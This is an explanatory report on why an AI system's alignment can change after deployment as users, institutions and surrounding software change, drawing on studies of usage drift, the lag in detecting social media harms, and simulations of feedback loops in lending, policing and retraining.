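# Reassessing AI system alignment after deployment as users and institutions adapt

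## What changes after an AI system is released

For people outside the laboratory, alignment is how far an AI system's behaviour in actual use serves the intentions and interests of its users and of others it affects. This is broader than what tests before release measure. The developer, meaning the organisation that builds and updates the system, gives it sets of questions and tasks, scores the answers, and releases it if the scores are good enough. People then tend to call the system aligned, as if its alignment were fixed at release. But the way people use the system keeps changing after the tests end, so its alignment can change too, even if the developer makes no further changes to the system.

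In a hypothetical case, a general assistant (a chatbot that answers questions and drafts text) has 10 million weekly users. Its developer also licenses it to a hospital group, which becomes a deployer, an organisation that uses the system in its own work. The assistant did well on every test at release, and nobody has altered it since. A year later, its users may include many teenagers who weren't there at the start. Some early users may have stopped checking its answers, and the hospitals may have reorganised their shifts around it. If the developer ran the old tests again, the scores would be about the same, but the developer would learn very little from them about whether the assistant still serves these people well.

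### What a test before release measures

In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) express deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C). M is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. S is the scaffolding around the model: its instructions, memory, retrieval, interface and tools. C is the context, which includes the user population, the kind of task and the oversight arrangements. Testing M alone can determine B only if S and C stay fixed or don't affect B, and neither is usually true in real deployments.

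In their medical example, two clinics use the same model. One passes each question straight to the model and returns its first answer. The other uses software that makes the model first ask for the patient's history, current medications and allergies. When asked about a drug interaction, the first system answers the question as asked, while the second waits until it has the missing information. The two systems can't be distinguished by testing the weights, which are identical.

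They also examined 16 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). None measured whether a system helps its user check an answer, and only one gave even partial credit for letting the user steer how the system reaches it. They then ran three models under four kinds of scaffolding and had coders rate 180 transcripts. Instructions to support checking raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to 2.00 on a two-point scale, but GPT-4o stayed at 0.33 with the same instructions. A developer therefore can't assume that a safeguard that works with one model will work with the next.

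One objection is that companies already monitor their deployed systems through usage data and live comparisons of versions. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that clicks, retention and task completion show whether a system meets the deployer's goals, but not whether users can check what they get. Another objection is that only model tests are cheap to run and comparable across laboratories. They agree that the tests are comparable, but answer that this doesn't make them valid evidence about deployment.

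The formula is hard to dispute, but its importance depends on how strongly S and C affect behaviour in practice. The experiment varied only the scaffolding and the model, and it compared systems side by side rather than over time. Applying the formula to changes over time is a small step, though, because C includes user populations and oversight arrangements. Both change after release, so B can change while M stays constant.

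### Four sources of change

Model change is any alteration to the system itself, including its weights, instructions, safeguards, tools and serving software. The definition is this wide because problems often start outside the weights. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, complained correctly for about two months that it had got worse. Willison (2026), summarizing Anthropic's investigation, noted that the cause was three faults in the software around the models, not the models themselves. On March 26, Anthropic had released a change meant to clear the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept clearing it on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. Another fault was that Anthropic had set the default reasoning effort to medium. It added notices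 telling users they could change the setting, found that most left it alone, and reversed the decision on April 7.

Anthropic's own tests missed all three faults because, according to InfoQ (2026), staff were using different builds from the public, the bug appeared only in stale sessions, and the test suite was too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality from a change in instructions.

Composition change is a change in who uses the system or for what. It moves averages even if no individual changes. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, studied Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. Over those months, simple factual look-ups fell from 62.4% of tasks to 49.2%, while text generation rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Most of the shift came from newcomers with different habits, rather than from existing users learning to do more with the tool. They compared the first and last quarters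 of each person's active days for nearly 12,000 users and found that individuals changed little. Users' messages grew 6–10% more complex, and the corresponding changes in the whole population were about three times as large. In the same way, the invented assistant could receive a larger share of health questions purely because a new group signed up, and tests built around its first users would fit the new group badly.

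Individual adaptation is a change over time in how the same person uses or relies on the system. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) analysed chat histories that 300 people had obtained under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and donated. The share of participants who treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once in the month rose from about 40% in May 2024 to nearly 70% by mid-2025. Participants also brought it a wider range of topics. But OpenAI released GPT-4o, which added voice, in May 2024, and people used ChatGPT as a companion in 35.2% of spoken turns, compared with 13.7% of other turns. ChatGPT's use of human-like language also roughly doubled from mid-2024 onwards, while participants addressed it as a person about as often as before. Some of this adaptation is probably a response to changes in the model, and it is hard to separate their effect statistically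 from other causes.

The two studies found opposite results on breadth of use. Copilot users pursued 10–30% fewer kinds of task and topic by the end of their time in the data, whereas ChatGPT users broadened their use. Karnam and colleagues included only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, whose histories averaged about two years. Heavy long-term users may simply differ from people who occasionally use a search assistant.

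Neither study shows directly whether people still check the answers they get, which may be the change that matters most for alignment. Long and Chilton (2026), in *SPEAR*, imagine a traveller whose booking agent has done well several times. The traveller starts reading only the summary of each itinerary, then lets the agent book any flight under $400 without asking. Nothing in the logs would look wrong. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) adds that a user's experience may improve even as the system's outputs come to depend less on the current message and more on past conversations. Both papers are conceptual and report no measurements, but they give good reason not to rely on satisfaction scores to detect such problems.

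Institutional adaptation is a change in an organisation's rules, staffing, skills or incentives in response to the system. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) retells a well-known case that did not involve AI, the sociologist Steve Barley's study of the arrival of CT scanners in two otherwise identical hospitals. Radiologists and technicians were already struggling over authority, and the scanner led to new disputes over who could run it and who could interpret its results. A test of image quality would not have revealed these disputes.

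### The ripple effect trap

Selbst and colleagues described five "traps" that researchers working on fair machine learning can fall into when they treat a model as separable from its social setting. One, the ripple effect trap, is failing to understand how putting a technology into an existing social system changes that system's behaviour and values.

The main example is the pre-trial risk score, which estimates whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. A developer can show that the score is fair at certain thresholds, but the judge makes the decision and may defer to the score because it looks rigorous or resist it as a private company's intrusion. Judges may also use scores differently once they see them every day. Values can shift as well. Lawyers recognise at least seven purposes of punishment, and a score used at sentencing quantifies only one of them, keeping dangerous people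 locked up. Rehabilitation may receive less weight because it isn't quantified.

They name two mechanisms behind such ripples. Reinforcement politics, a term from the computer scientist Rob Kling, means that existing groups use the arrival of a technology to defend or extend their power, as in Barley's hospitals. Reactivity means that people change their behaviour because something measures them, and so alter the very setting the tool was built for. People game credit scores, and academics game publication counts. COMPAS, a commercial risk score, relied partly on a questionnaire that asked defendants how many of their friends had been arrested. A defendant who guesses the purpose has every reason to lie, and a model that assumes honest answers will then go wrong. (Selbst and colleagues offer this as a likely outcome; they had not observed it.)

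Both mechanisms could occur in the invented hospital group. Managers might cite the assistant as a reason to stop assigning discharge letters to junior doctors. Nurses might learn which phrases lead it to mark a patient as urgent and start using them.

Selbst and colleagues propose a mostly procedural remedy. Designers should ask whether a tool's effects on its setting are predictable enough that the problem it solves will stay the same. They should bring in someone who knows the field and work through "what if" scenarios, such as a newly elected local government using a tool to keep people in jail when it was meant to reduce detention. They should also run pilot studies to learn, for instance, whether judges follow the recommendations at all. If the findings are unfavorable, they should reconsider building the tool.

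This advice is sensible but clearly incomplete, because nearly all of it applies before full deployment. According to the paper, judges may treat a familiar score differently from a new one, and a pilot of a few months would miss that. The exercise can still produce a list of things to watch for later.

In *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025) trace how effects spread across the algorithmic, operational, organisational and institutional levels. In their example, a biased recommender shows some jobseekers fewer suitable vacancies. The jobseekers ask caseworkers to explain, agencies spend time on complaints, and employers reach fewer qualified applicants. Each party sees only its own part of the problem, and De Troya and colleagues concede that the field still lacks a way to understand such effects as a whole.

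### Detecting a change in time

The detection lag is the time between the start of a harmful change and evidence good enough to act on. A change is detected in time if this lag is shorter than the time the change takes to become hard to reverse.

For the Claude Code faults, L was a matter of weeks. Anthropic could restore a default at any time, so R was long and detection came in time, although users got worse work in the meantime. Habits may be much harder to reverse. Hicke and Tomlinson cite research by Zhu and colleagues in which people's ways of phrasing requests formed within their first three to five conversations. Nobody has shown that reliance forms as quickly, but if it does, R for a new user could be a matter of days.

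Good evidence about how AI affects people takes time to gather. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters, and followed up about a year later. Only 439 responded, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots altogether. The study links sustained companionship with lower well-being, but a harm found this way has already had a year to develop. Shorter studies can pick up earlier signs. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants rated a chatbot as more competent and useful from one session to the next, felt closer to it, and disclosed more. A developer who acts on these signs has weaker evidence, because growing closeness isn't yet harm.

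When an institution adapts to an AI system, evidence of a problem can take a long time to arrive, and nobody may know how long the change will remain reversible. Suppose a hospital group stops training new staff in a task that its AI assistant now does, and training a replacement takes three years. If evidence of a problem arrives after two years, the group can rebuild the skill only if enough experienced people are still there to teach it.

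According to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), deployment can change the target of alignment itself, for example if contact with AI systems gradually makes people more willing to accept AI agency. Users who are asked in the third year whether the assistant serves them well will judge it by the standards they hold then. Without a record of what they wanted at the start, nobody can tell whether the system has improved or users have come to expect less.

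### What monitoring covers so far

In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field that drew on three workshops and 87 papers. The survey found broad agreement that tests before release, mostly in controlled settings, need to be complemented by monitoring afterwards, but little agreement on methods or even terms. It sorted monitoring into six categories, shown here with an example question for each about the invented assistant.

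| Category | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Are its summaries as accurate as at release? |
| Operational | Whether service stays consistent across the infrastructure | Do responses slow down at busy hours? |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact, including quality and transparency | Do doctors still open the source documents? |
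| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Can an outsider extract patient data? |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | Does its use in wards meet medical rules? |
| Large-scale impacts | Properties with wide downstream effects on human flourishing | Do some groups of users fare worse? |

Human factors had the longest list of problems, and workshop participants discussed the category more than the published papers did. Rao and colleagues list insufficient research on human-AI feedback loops among the gaps in this category. In a feedback loop, a system's outputs change people or data, which then change the system's later inputs or training. One participant called the loop between people and system a factor "we're not thinking about enough". Another asked how to document the ways using these systems changes users' behaviour.

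The finding rests mainly on expert opinion, and Rao and colleagues use the term loosely, to include feeding customer comments back into training. Still, it fits the evidence on individual adaptation, where two of the larger studies reached opposite results on something as basic as breadth of use.

Institutional adaptation is covered less well because it has no category of its own. To keep the task manageable, Rao and colleagues limited their survey to the AI system and the components that interact with it directly, leaving out societal indicators and wider economic trends. If a hospital group decided to stop training people in a skill, that decision would be counted only if someone chose to classify it under human factors or large-scale impacts. NIST lists who should make that choice as an open question. Participants also described long-term tracking as a burden, and one asked whether anyone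 had established performance baselines.

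## How long social media harms took to detect

Social media is the closest precedent for a technology that spread to most of a population within a few years and was then suspected of harming it. The suspected harm with the longest record is to the mental health of adolescents and young adults. Researchers still disagree about the size of this harm, but the dates of the main events are clear and give a rough idea of how much time a monitor of an AI system may have.

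### From mass adoption to court verdicts

Facebook started at Harvard in February 2004. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) reports that by September 2005, about 85% of students at the colleges with access had a profile. Facebook opened to the general public in September 2006. In March 2011, the American Academy of Pediatrics gave doctors a prominent early warning about "Facebook depression", a condition that researchers had proposed but barely studied.

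Facebook's staff later studied the effects of Instagram, which the company owns, but the public learned of this only through a leak. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, copied internal documents, and The Wall Street Journal began reporting on them in September 2021. Staff had written on a 2019 slide that Instagram made body-image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The company replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. The figure was also based on what the girls themselves reported, which can't establish that Instagram was the cause. Still, the finding was a good reason to run a stronger study, and for about two years only the company knew of it.

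Several US states then investigated the company, by now renamed Meta, and sued it in 2023 (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). In March 2026, before the states' case was resolved, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. A judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict, Law360 reported in *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*, and Meta appealed. In August Meta agreed to pay the states up to $17 billion over ten years, subject to court approval. Scientific American noted that the company denied all wrongdoing.

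| Date | Step | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| September 2006 | Facebook opens to the general public | |
| March 2011 | Pediatricians warn of "Facebook depression" | 4 years 6 months |
| 2019 | Facebook's staff link Instagram to worse body image in some girls | About 8 years |
| March 2020 | Economists publish an experiment in which they paid people to leave Facebook | About 1 year |
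| August 2021 | Economists release a study of Facebook's arrival at US colleges | 1 year 5 months |
| September 2021 | The Wall Street Journal reports on the internal research | 1 month |
| May 2023 | The US Surgeon General issues an advisory on social media and youth mental health | 1 year 8 months |
| December 2025 | Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s takes effect | 2 years 7 months |
| March 2026 | A Los Angeles jury finds Meta and YouTube liable | 3 months |
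| August 2026 | Meta settles with the states | 5 months |

The detection lag depends on what evidence counts as sufficient to act on. Counting from September 2006, Facebook's staff had an internal warning after about 13 years, the college study came after 15, and the Los Angeles verdict came after 19 and a half. Each figure is four years shorter for harms specific to Instagram, which launched in October 2010. Thousands of suits by individuals and school districts continue, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026).

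### Two causal studies

Unhappy people may use social media more, so a correlation between use and unhappiness is weak evidence that one causes the other. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) addressed this with a randomized experiment, a design that researchers applied to AI in 2026. The main sample was people who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day and would deactivate their accounts for a month for $102. The researchers paid a randomly chosen group to stay off Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm election.

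Those who left Facebook spent more time watching television alone and socializing with family and friends. They knew less about the news and were less politically polarized. Their subjective well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how far scores typically fall from the average). They also used Facebook much less after the experiment ended, so the habit was at least partly reversible for these adults.

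Participants in the experiment left Facebook while their friends stayed on it, which may feel quite different from living in a community without Facebook. Experiments of this kind have the same limit for any technology people use together. Participants also knew they were being paid to quit, which may have affected their answers about how they felt.

Braghieri and colleagues could study whole communities because Facebook had admitted colleges gradually, checking that each user had a college email address. They combined the dates of its arrival at 775 colleges with more than 430,000 responses to the National College Health Assessment, a twice-yearly survey of students, from spring 2000 to spring 2008. Simply comparing colleges with and without Facebook would have misled them, since the colleges that got it early were more selective and their students had worse mental health to begin with.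 They compared changes over time instead, a method called difference-in-differences. In simplified form, their equation is:

Y = α(g) + δ(t) + β × Facebook(g,t) + controls + error

Y is a student's score on an index of poor mental health. The term α(g) accounts for lasting differences between groups of colleges that got Facebook at different times, and δ(t) accounts for anything that affected all students in survey wave t, such as a weak job market. Facebook(g,t) is 1 if group g had access by that wave and 0 otherwise, so β estimates the effect of Facebook's arrival. If scores worsened by 0.10 at colleges that had just gained access and by 0.02 at colleges still without access, the estimate would be 0.08. This method works only if scores in the two groups would have changed in parallel without Facebook, so Braghieri and colleagues checked whether trends differed before its arrival and repeated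 the analysis with other estimators.

They found that Facebook's arrival worsened the index by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22% of the effect of losing a job. They equate this to a rise of two percentage points in the share of students with depression, from a baseline of 25%. The effect was largest among students whose age, sex and other fixed characteristics put them at higher risk of mental illness, and grew with longer exposure. It was also larger for students living off campus and for those outside fraternities and sororities, which fits the idea that Facebook encouraged students to compare their social lives unfavourably with other people's.

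The design is strong, but the findings apply to college students and to the Facebook of 2004–2006, which lacked many later features. The outcomes are self-reported, and the average response rate was 37% in the waves where it is known.

### Why the evidence came late

Students had answered the last of these surveys by spring 2008, but Braghieri and colleagues did not release the first version of their study, a working paper, until August 2021. Much of the difficulty was finding out when each college got Facebook. Academic studies from 2012 and 2015 had published the dates for the first 100 colleges. For the other 675, Braghieri and colleagues searched the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, for copies of Facebook's front page, which used to list newly admitted colleges. In autumn 2005 Facebook moved the list to a page that the archive rarely copied, so the usable record ends then.

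The association that ran the survey then had to match these dates to its responses and remove details that could identify a college. Some of the statistical methods for checking a staggered rollout became available only in 2020 and 2021. Researchers' motive for looking also grew slowly, as the number of Americans aged 18–23 reporting a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83% between 2008 and 2018. Still, detection did not have to take fifteen years. If Facebook had published its rollout dates, someone could probably have run the basic comparison soon after 2008.

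The baseline existed by luck, since nobody had designed the survey to study social media and it included no questions about it. After spring 2008 its owners revised it so heavily that later answers are hard to compare with earlier ones. Researchers therefore could not have followed the same measures into the years when smartphones spread.

The comparison group of colleges without Facebook disappeared even faster. By the end of 2005, less than two years after Facebook's launch, the vast majority of US colleges had access. Nearly the whole student body of a college joined within days, according to one account that Braghieri and colleagues quote. After that, researchers could still pay individuals to leave, but they could no longer observe a typical American college without Facebook. The chance to collect the evidence lasted less than two years, although the evidence took fifteen years to appear.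 For a monitor, the length of that window is probably the most useful number in this history.

Companies held most of the remaining data. Facebook could experiment on its own users, as it did in 2012 when it altered the emotional tone of their news feeds, but outsiders needed its permission or had to recruit people themselves. They also needed many people, because the effects were small. By a standard calculation, a trial needs about 2,200 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.085 standard deviations. If the effect builds up over several semesters, researchers must also keep those people in the trial for that long.

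### Whether there was a large harm to detect

Many researchers doubt that social media greatly harmed young people's mental health. In 2019 the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski estimated from three large surveys that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescents' well-being. In 2023 the US Surgeon General warned that there wasn't enough evidence to call social media sufficiently safe for children, but later that year a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the literature did not support the claim that social media changes adolescent health at the population level.

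These positions are compatible, since one concerns proof of safety and the other proof of harm. But they lead to very different policies, and newer research hasn't settled the matter. *Informing Policy Responses to Digital Technology Use and Youth Mental Health*, a review of studies published over five years, describes the relationship between technology use and mental health as complex and running in both directions, and finds that strong causal claims can't yet be made. But it also lists many documented risks, from cyberbullying to sextortion. Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025), in *From social media to artificial intelligence*, want researchers to fix the recurring weaknesses in this literature so that studies of AI and children don't repeat them.

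Researchers disagree partly about which studies deserve the most weight. Observational studies often find worrying associations, while randomized trials tend to find small, conflicting or null effects, as Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) note in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*. Reviewers who trust trials most tend to conclude that the worry is overstated. Bak-Coleman and colleagues object to ranking trials highest because trials also rest on assumptions. A trial that removes one person from a network can miss effects on everyone in it.

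After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media* counts the testimony of parents, teachers and clinicians as evidence. This includes a 2025 survey in which 44% of parents named social media as the most negative influence on teenagers' mental health. Such testimony is available early and includes harms that surveys may not cover. But parents' answers may partly reflect the public debate they read about in the news.

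A small average effect can still matter in a large population. A rise in depression of two percentage points among the invented assistant's 10 million users would mean 200,000 more people with depression. Sceptics fairly reply that modest biases can easily produce small effects. If mental health trends had already differed slightly between colleges before Facebook arrived, part of the 0.085 estimate could reflect those differences. Braghieri and colleagues also calculate that Facebook explains about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students over two decades, but acknowledge that this requires relatively strong assumptions.

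The evidence that social media harms some young people is fairly good, but researchers still dispute whether it does large harm across the population. If the sceptics are right, the timeline partly measures how long courts and governments took to act on a belief, rather than how long a large harm went undetected. The verdicts can't resolve that dispute, because a jury decides whether a company is liable in a particular case. Either way, researchers still disagree after twenty years, so a developer who waited for them to agree would not have acted yet.

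### Proposals for faster evidence

*Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, 2025) starts with Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London who died by suicide in 2017. A coroner's inquest named "the negative effects of online content" as one of the causes, while scientists were still debating whether such content harms people. Sceptics often cite Orben's own estimates, but she evidently thinks small average effects are no reason to accept slow science.

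Orben and Matias describe a cycle, which the University of Cambridge summarizes. Companies underfund safety research and leave it to independent scientists, who lack money and data. The scientists can't produce causal evidence in time, so governments can't regulate well, and companies have even less reason to fund the research. Their proposals address different parts of this cycle:

- Public registries would collect reports of harm, much as crash reports inform car safety. Existing records, such as mortality data, could also note whether digital technology was involved.
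- Under a system of "minimum viable evidence", panels of affected people or experts would decide how much evidence is enough to begin testing a remedy. The threshold would fall if a company obstructed research or hid its own safety tests.
- Researchers would test remedies while still gathering evidence of harm, instead of waiting for proof of cause.
- An independent body would rank products by their potential for harm, as already happens with chemicals, to reward safer designs.

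A registry could cut the lag to the first signal from years to weeks. But people choose whether to report, and nobody knows how many users had no problem, so a sudden rise in reports may only reflect a news story. Lower thresholds will also produce more false alarms, which is acceptable if the remedy is easy to apply and undo, such as changing a default setting, but much less so if it is a national ban.

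Researchers were able to publish evidence on Australia's social media ban for under-16s about six months after it began because they knew the start date in advance and had a baseline. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that a team led by the University of Newcastle surveyed 408 adolescents before the ban and again three months after it began, and published the results in June 2026. More than 85% of under-16s were still using restricted platforms, and roughly 15–19% of the adolescents reported using fake accounts. However, the study measured use, which changes faster than mental health. The results also suggest that acting late is less effective, since the ban barely changed a habit that had already become normal.

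### How far the comparison applies to AI assistants

The developer of the invented assistant holds the conversations, just as Facebook held its data. Outside researchers may see even less than they could on social media, where many posts are public. Adoption is also fast enough to leave no comparison groups. Orben and Matias point out that companies have given generative AI products to millions of people before completing basic safety tests. If the hospital group switched on the assistant in every ward at once, it would have no wards without it to compare against, so it would have to record how staff work beforehand.

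AI developers have richer data than social media companies, which mostly see what people view, click and post. Users often tell an assistant directly that they are lonely or want it to make a decision for them, and automated classifiers can count such messages across millions of conversations within days. But the classifiers can't measure users' sleep, grades or friendships, or whether users still check the assistant's answers.

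Central updates also let developers fix problems faster. If the developer finds that the assistant encourages dependence, it can change the model for all 10 million users at once. But a company that can make such a change may not do so. Meta could change Instagram centrally too, yet Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that the company consistently put profit before safety, according to Ortutay and Chan. The head of Instagram defended the company's record. Frequent updates also make long studies harder to interpret, because people who enrol in January may be using a different model by June.

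## Simulating long-term effects before release

The evidence on social media came late partly because researchers had to wait for any harm to happen before they could measure it. A simulation can run before anyone uses the system. The developer specifies how the system makes decisions and how people might respond, and a computer simulates months or years of use in minutes or hours. This exposes no users to risk and requires no surveillance, but the results depend heavily on the assumptions about how people respond.

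### The parts of a simulation

Most simulations of a deployed decision system have the same five parts. The table shows them for a bank that uses a model to approve loans, which is the standard example in this research, and for the invented hospital group.

| Part | Bank | Hospital group |
|---|---|---|
| State of the population | Each applicant's credit score | How often doctors check the assistant's draft letters |
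| Decision rule | Lend to applicants above a threshold | The assistant drafts a letter, and a doctor edits or approves it |
| People's response | Repaying raises a borrower's score, and defaulting lowers it | Doctors check less after a run of good drafts |
| Retraining | The bank refits its model to recent repayments | The developer trains the next version on approved letters |
| Outcome | The gap in average score between two groups | Errors that reach patients |

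In each round, the computer applies the decision rule to the current state, changes the state according to the response, retrains the model if the design calls for it, and records the outcome. The next round starts from the changed state. Since people don't all respond alike, the response usually includes some randomness, so the developer repeats the run many times to see how widely the results vary.

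The hospital column contains a feedback loop. When a doctor approves a letter without reading it, any errors enter the training data as if they were correct, and the next version of the system may make them more often.

How people respond to the system is the hardest part to simulate accurately. *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, by Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues, simulates lending where applicants can stop applying after repeated unjust refusals, or after seeing how the bank treats their peers. A simulation without that response would still count these people as applicants after they had left.

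### Early studies of lending and policing

Much of this work grew out of research on fairness in machine learning. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked whether rules meant to protect a disadvantaged group actually help it over time. Their model has a single round. In their simulation, a borrower who repays gains 75 points of credit score and one who defaults loses 150. If p is the chance of repayment, the expected change is:

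75p − 150(1 − p)

This is positive only if p is above two thirds, so lending to someone with a lower chance of repaying will leave that person worse off on average.

A bank needs a higher chance of repayment to profit from a loan than a borrower needs to benefit from it. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, it breaks even when the chance of repayment is 80%. A bank that only maximizes profit therefore turns away some people whom a loan would probably help, but it doesn't lend to people whom a loan would probably hurt. Requiring it to lend to two demographic groups at the same rate can lead it to make those harmful loans. Using 301,536 credit scores from 2003, Liu and colleagues found that, at that four-to-one ratio, equal lending rates led the bank to approve so many Black applicants with a low chance of repaying that the group's average score fell. When a default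 cost ten times the profit, the same rule did not lower the average, because the bank lent cautiously to everyone. Requiring equal approval rates only among people who would repay did not lower the average in either case.

Whether the rule helped or hurt therefore depended on the bank's profit margin, which nobody would learn from testing the credit model. The study is clearly limited by its assumption that a refusal leaves an applicant's score unchanged. Liu and colleagues stopped at one round partly because they thought the wider economy might matter more over longer periods.

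Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled police software over many rounds as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each of two areas. Each day the software draws a ball at random, sends the only officer to the matching area, and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the software adds another ball of that colour. Ensign and colleagues proved that if the officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one area and 11% in the other, the second area eventually gets all the patrols. If the rates are equal, the final split depends on luck and the number of balls at the start.

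They then used estimates of drug use in two areas of Oakland, California. Allocating officers in proportion to crime would have sent 56.7% of them to the area with more crime, but the simulation ended up sending 100% there. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced this error but did not eliminate it.

Ensign and colleagues' remedy is to discard some of the data. If police spend 90% of their time in one area, the software drops 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those in the other area. In the simulations, patrols then settled near the correct split. This works if police who visit an area discover crime at its true rate, and Ensign and colleagues accept that it may fail otherwise.

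The invented hospital group could create the same loop by accident. If its quality team audited the wards where it had already found the most errors, it would keep finding errors there and learn little about the other wards. The team could avoid this by auditing a random sample of letters from every ward.

### Searching many settings at once

In *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues simulated three simple systems, including one for lending, and showed that a one-time analysis can miss unfairness that develops later. Their components are available as Google's *ML-fairness-gym*, a toolkit for building such simulations.

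A developer still has to guess many of the numbers, such as how far a loan default lowers a credit score. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by simulating many combinations of plausible settings. The designer controls some settings, such as the decision rule, while others describe the outside world. For each combination, FairSense repeats the simulation until the average result is stable. It then fits a regression to find which settings explain most of the variation in long-term unfairness.

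| System | Combinations | Most important setting | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 768 | Whether the bank maximizes profit or equalizes approval among people who would repay | 77% |
| Opioid risk scores | 168 | Which of two types of model produces the score | 97% |
| Predictive policing | 105 | How often police discover crimes outside predicted hotspots | 69% |

US doctors and pharmacists see opioid risk scores when deciding whether to supply strong painkillers. Over the simulation, the gap in average score between men and women grew from 0.25% to 2.9%. Assumptions about how patients respond to a refused prescription made almost no difference to the result. If the simulation is right, the developer should spend its time choosing the model rather than refining its estimates of patient behaviour. A police department would learn most by measuring what its officers find outside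 the hotspots.

The search can also be fast. For lending, testing a well-chosen sample of 33 combinations ranked the settings in nearly the same order as testing all 768, and took six minutes instead of 2.3 hours.

Profit maximization ranked as the fairer lending rule, but fairness was measured by the largest increase in the gap in approval rates since the first round, so a rule that starts out very unequal and stays that way scores well. The rankings also depend on the range of values tried, because a setting that hardly varies in the search can't explain much of the variation.

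She and colleagues didn't check their simulations against the real world, which they say would be extremely difficult and ethically questionable. Instead they compared the results with earlier work, including the lending and policing studies above, and found them consistent. This is weak support, since they took many of their assumptions from the same studies. The agreement on lending is also loose, because in Liu and colleagues' simulations Black borrowers fared about equally well under the two rules that FairSense compared.

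### When retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed a general theory of these loops in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) describes the lending model of Liu and colleagues as another case.

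Let θ stand for the model's parameters, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results once people respond to that model. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data stay the same whichever model the developer releases. Here each release changes the data, and the developer retrains on what it then observes:

θ(next) = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D(θ(current))

The loss measures how wrong the predictions are. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it has produced gives back the same model.

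Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if:

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity ε is the most that the data distribution can move for each unit of change in the model. The other two numbers describe the loss. A large γ means that the loss curves sharply around its minimum, which gives retraining a more definite answer, and a large β means that its slope can change quickly when the model or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks if this number is below 1.

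A simple case from their proofs shows how this works. Suppose the invented assistant offers to make θ decisions a week for the average user. Without any offers, users would ask it to make one decision a week, and each decision it offers to make leads them to ask for ε more. Their average request is therefore 1 + εθ. At each update, the developer retrains the assistant to match the average request, so this becomes the new θ. With a squared loss, γ equals β, and the critical value of ε is 1. Starting from θ = 0, the updates go as follows:

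| ε | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 | Update 4 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.44 | 2.95 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 | 2.71 | 3.44 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 2.2 | 3.64 | 5.37 | Never settles |

When ε is below 1, the process settles at θ = 1/(1 − ε), the solution of θ = 1 + εθ. With ε = 0.5, the distance to the final value of 2 halves at every update. With ε = 1.2, each increase is larger than the one before. Real users have a limited number of decisions to hand over, so their requests would rise until they reached that limit.

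A model can be stable without being aligned. When ε is 0.5, the final model predicts users' requests perfectly, but users now hand over twice as many decisions as they would have without its offers. They may be glad to do so, or they may have lost confidence in their own judgement, and the prediction error would be zero in both cases. Only a record of how many decisions they originally handed over would reveal the change. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that a stable model may not be the best available predictor either, although Perdomo and colleagues proved that under certain conditions the stable and best models are close when ε is small.

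Two of the theory's assumptions limit its use for AI assistants. One is that the loss is strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with a single lowest point). The training losses of large language models don't have this shape. Retraining might still converge, but *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) stresses that convergence isn't guaranteed without this assumption.

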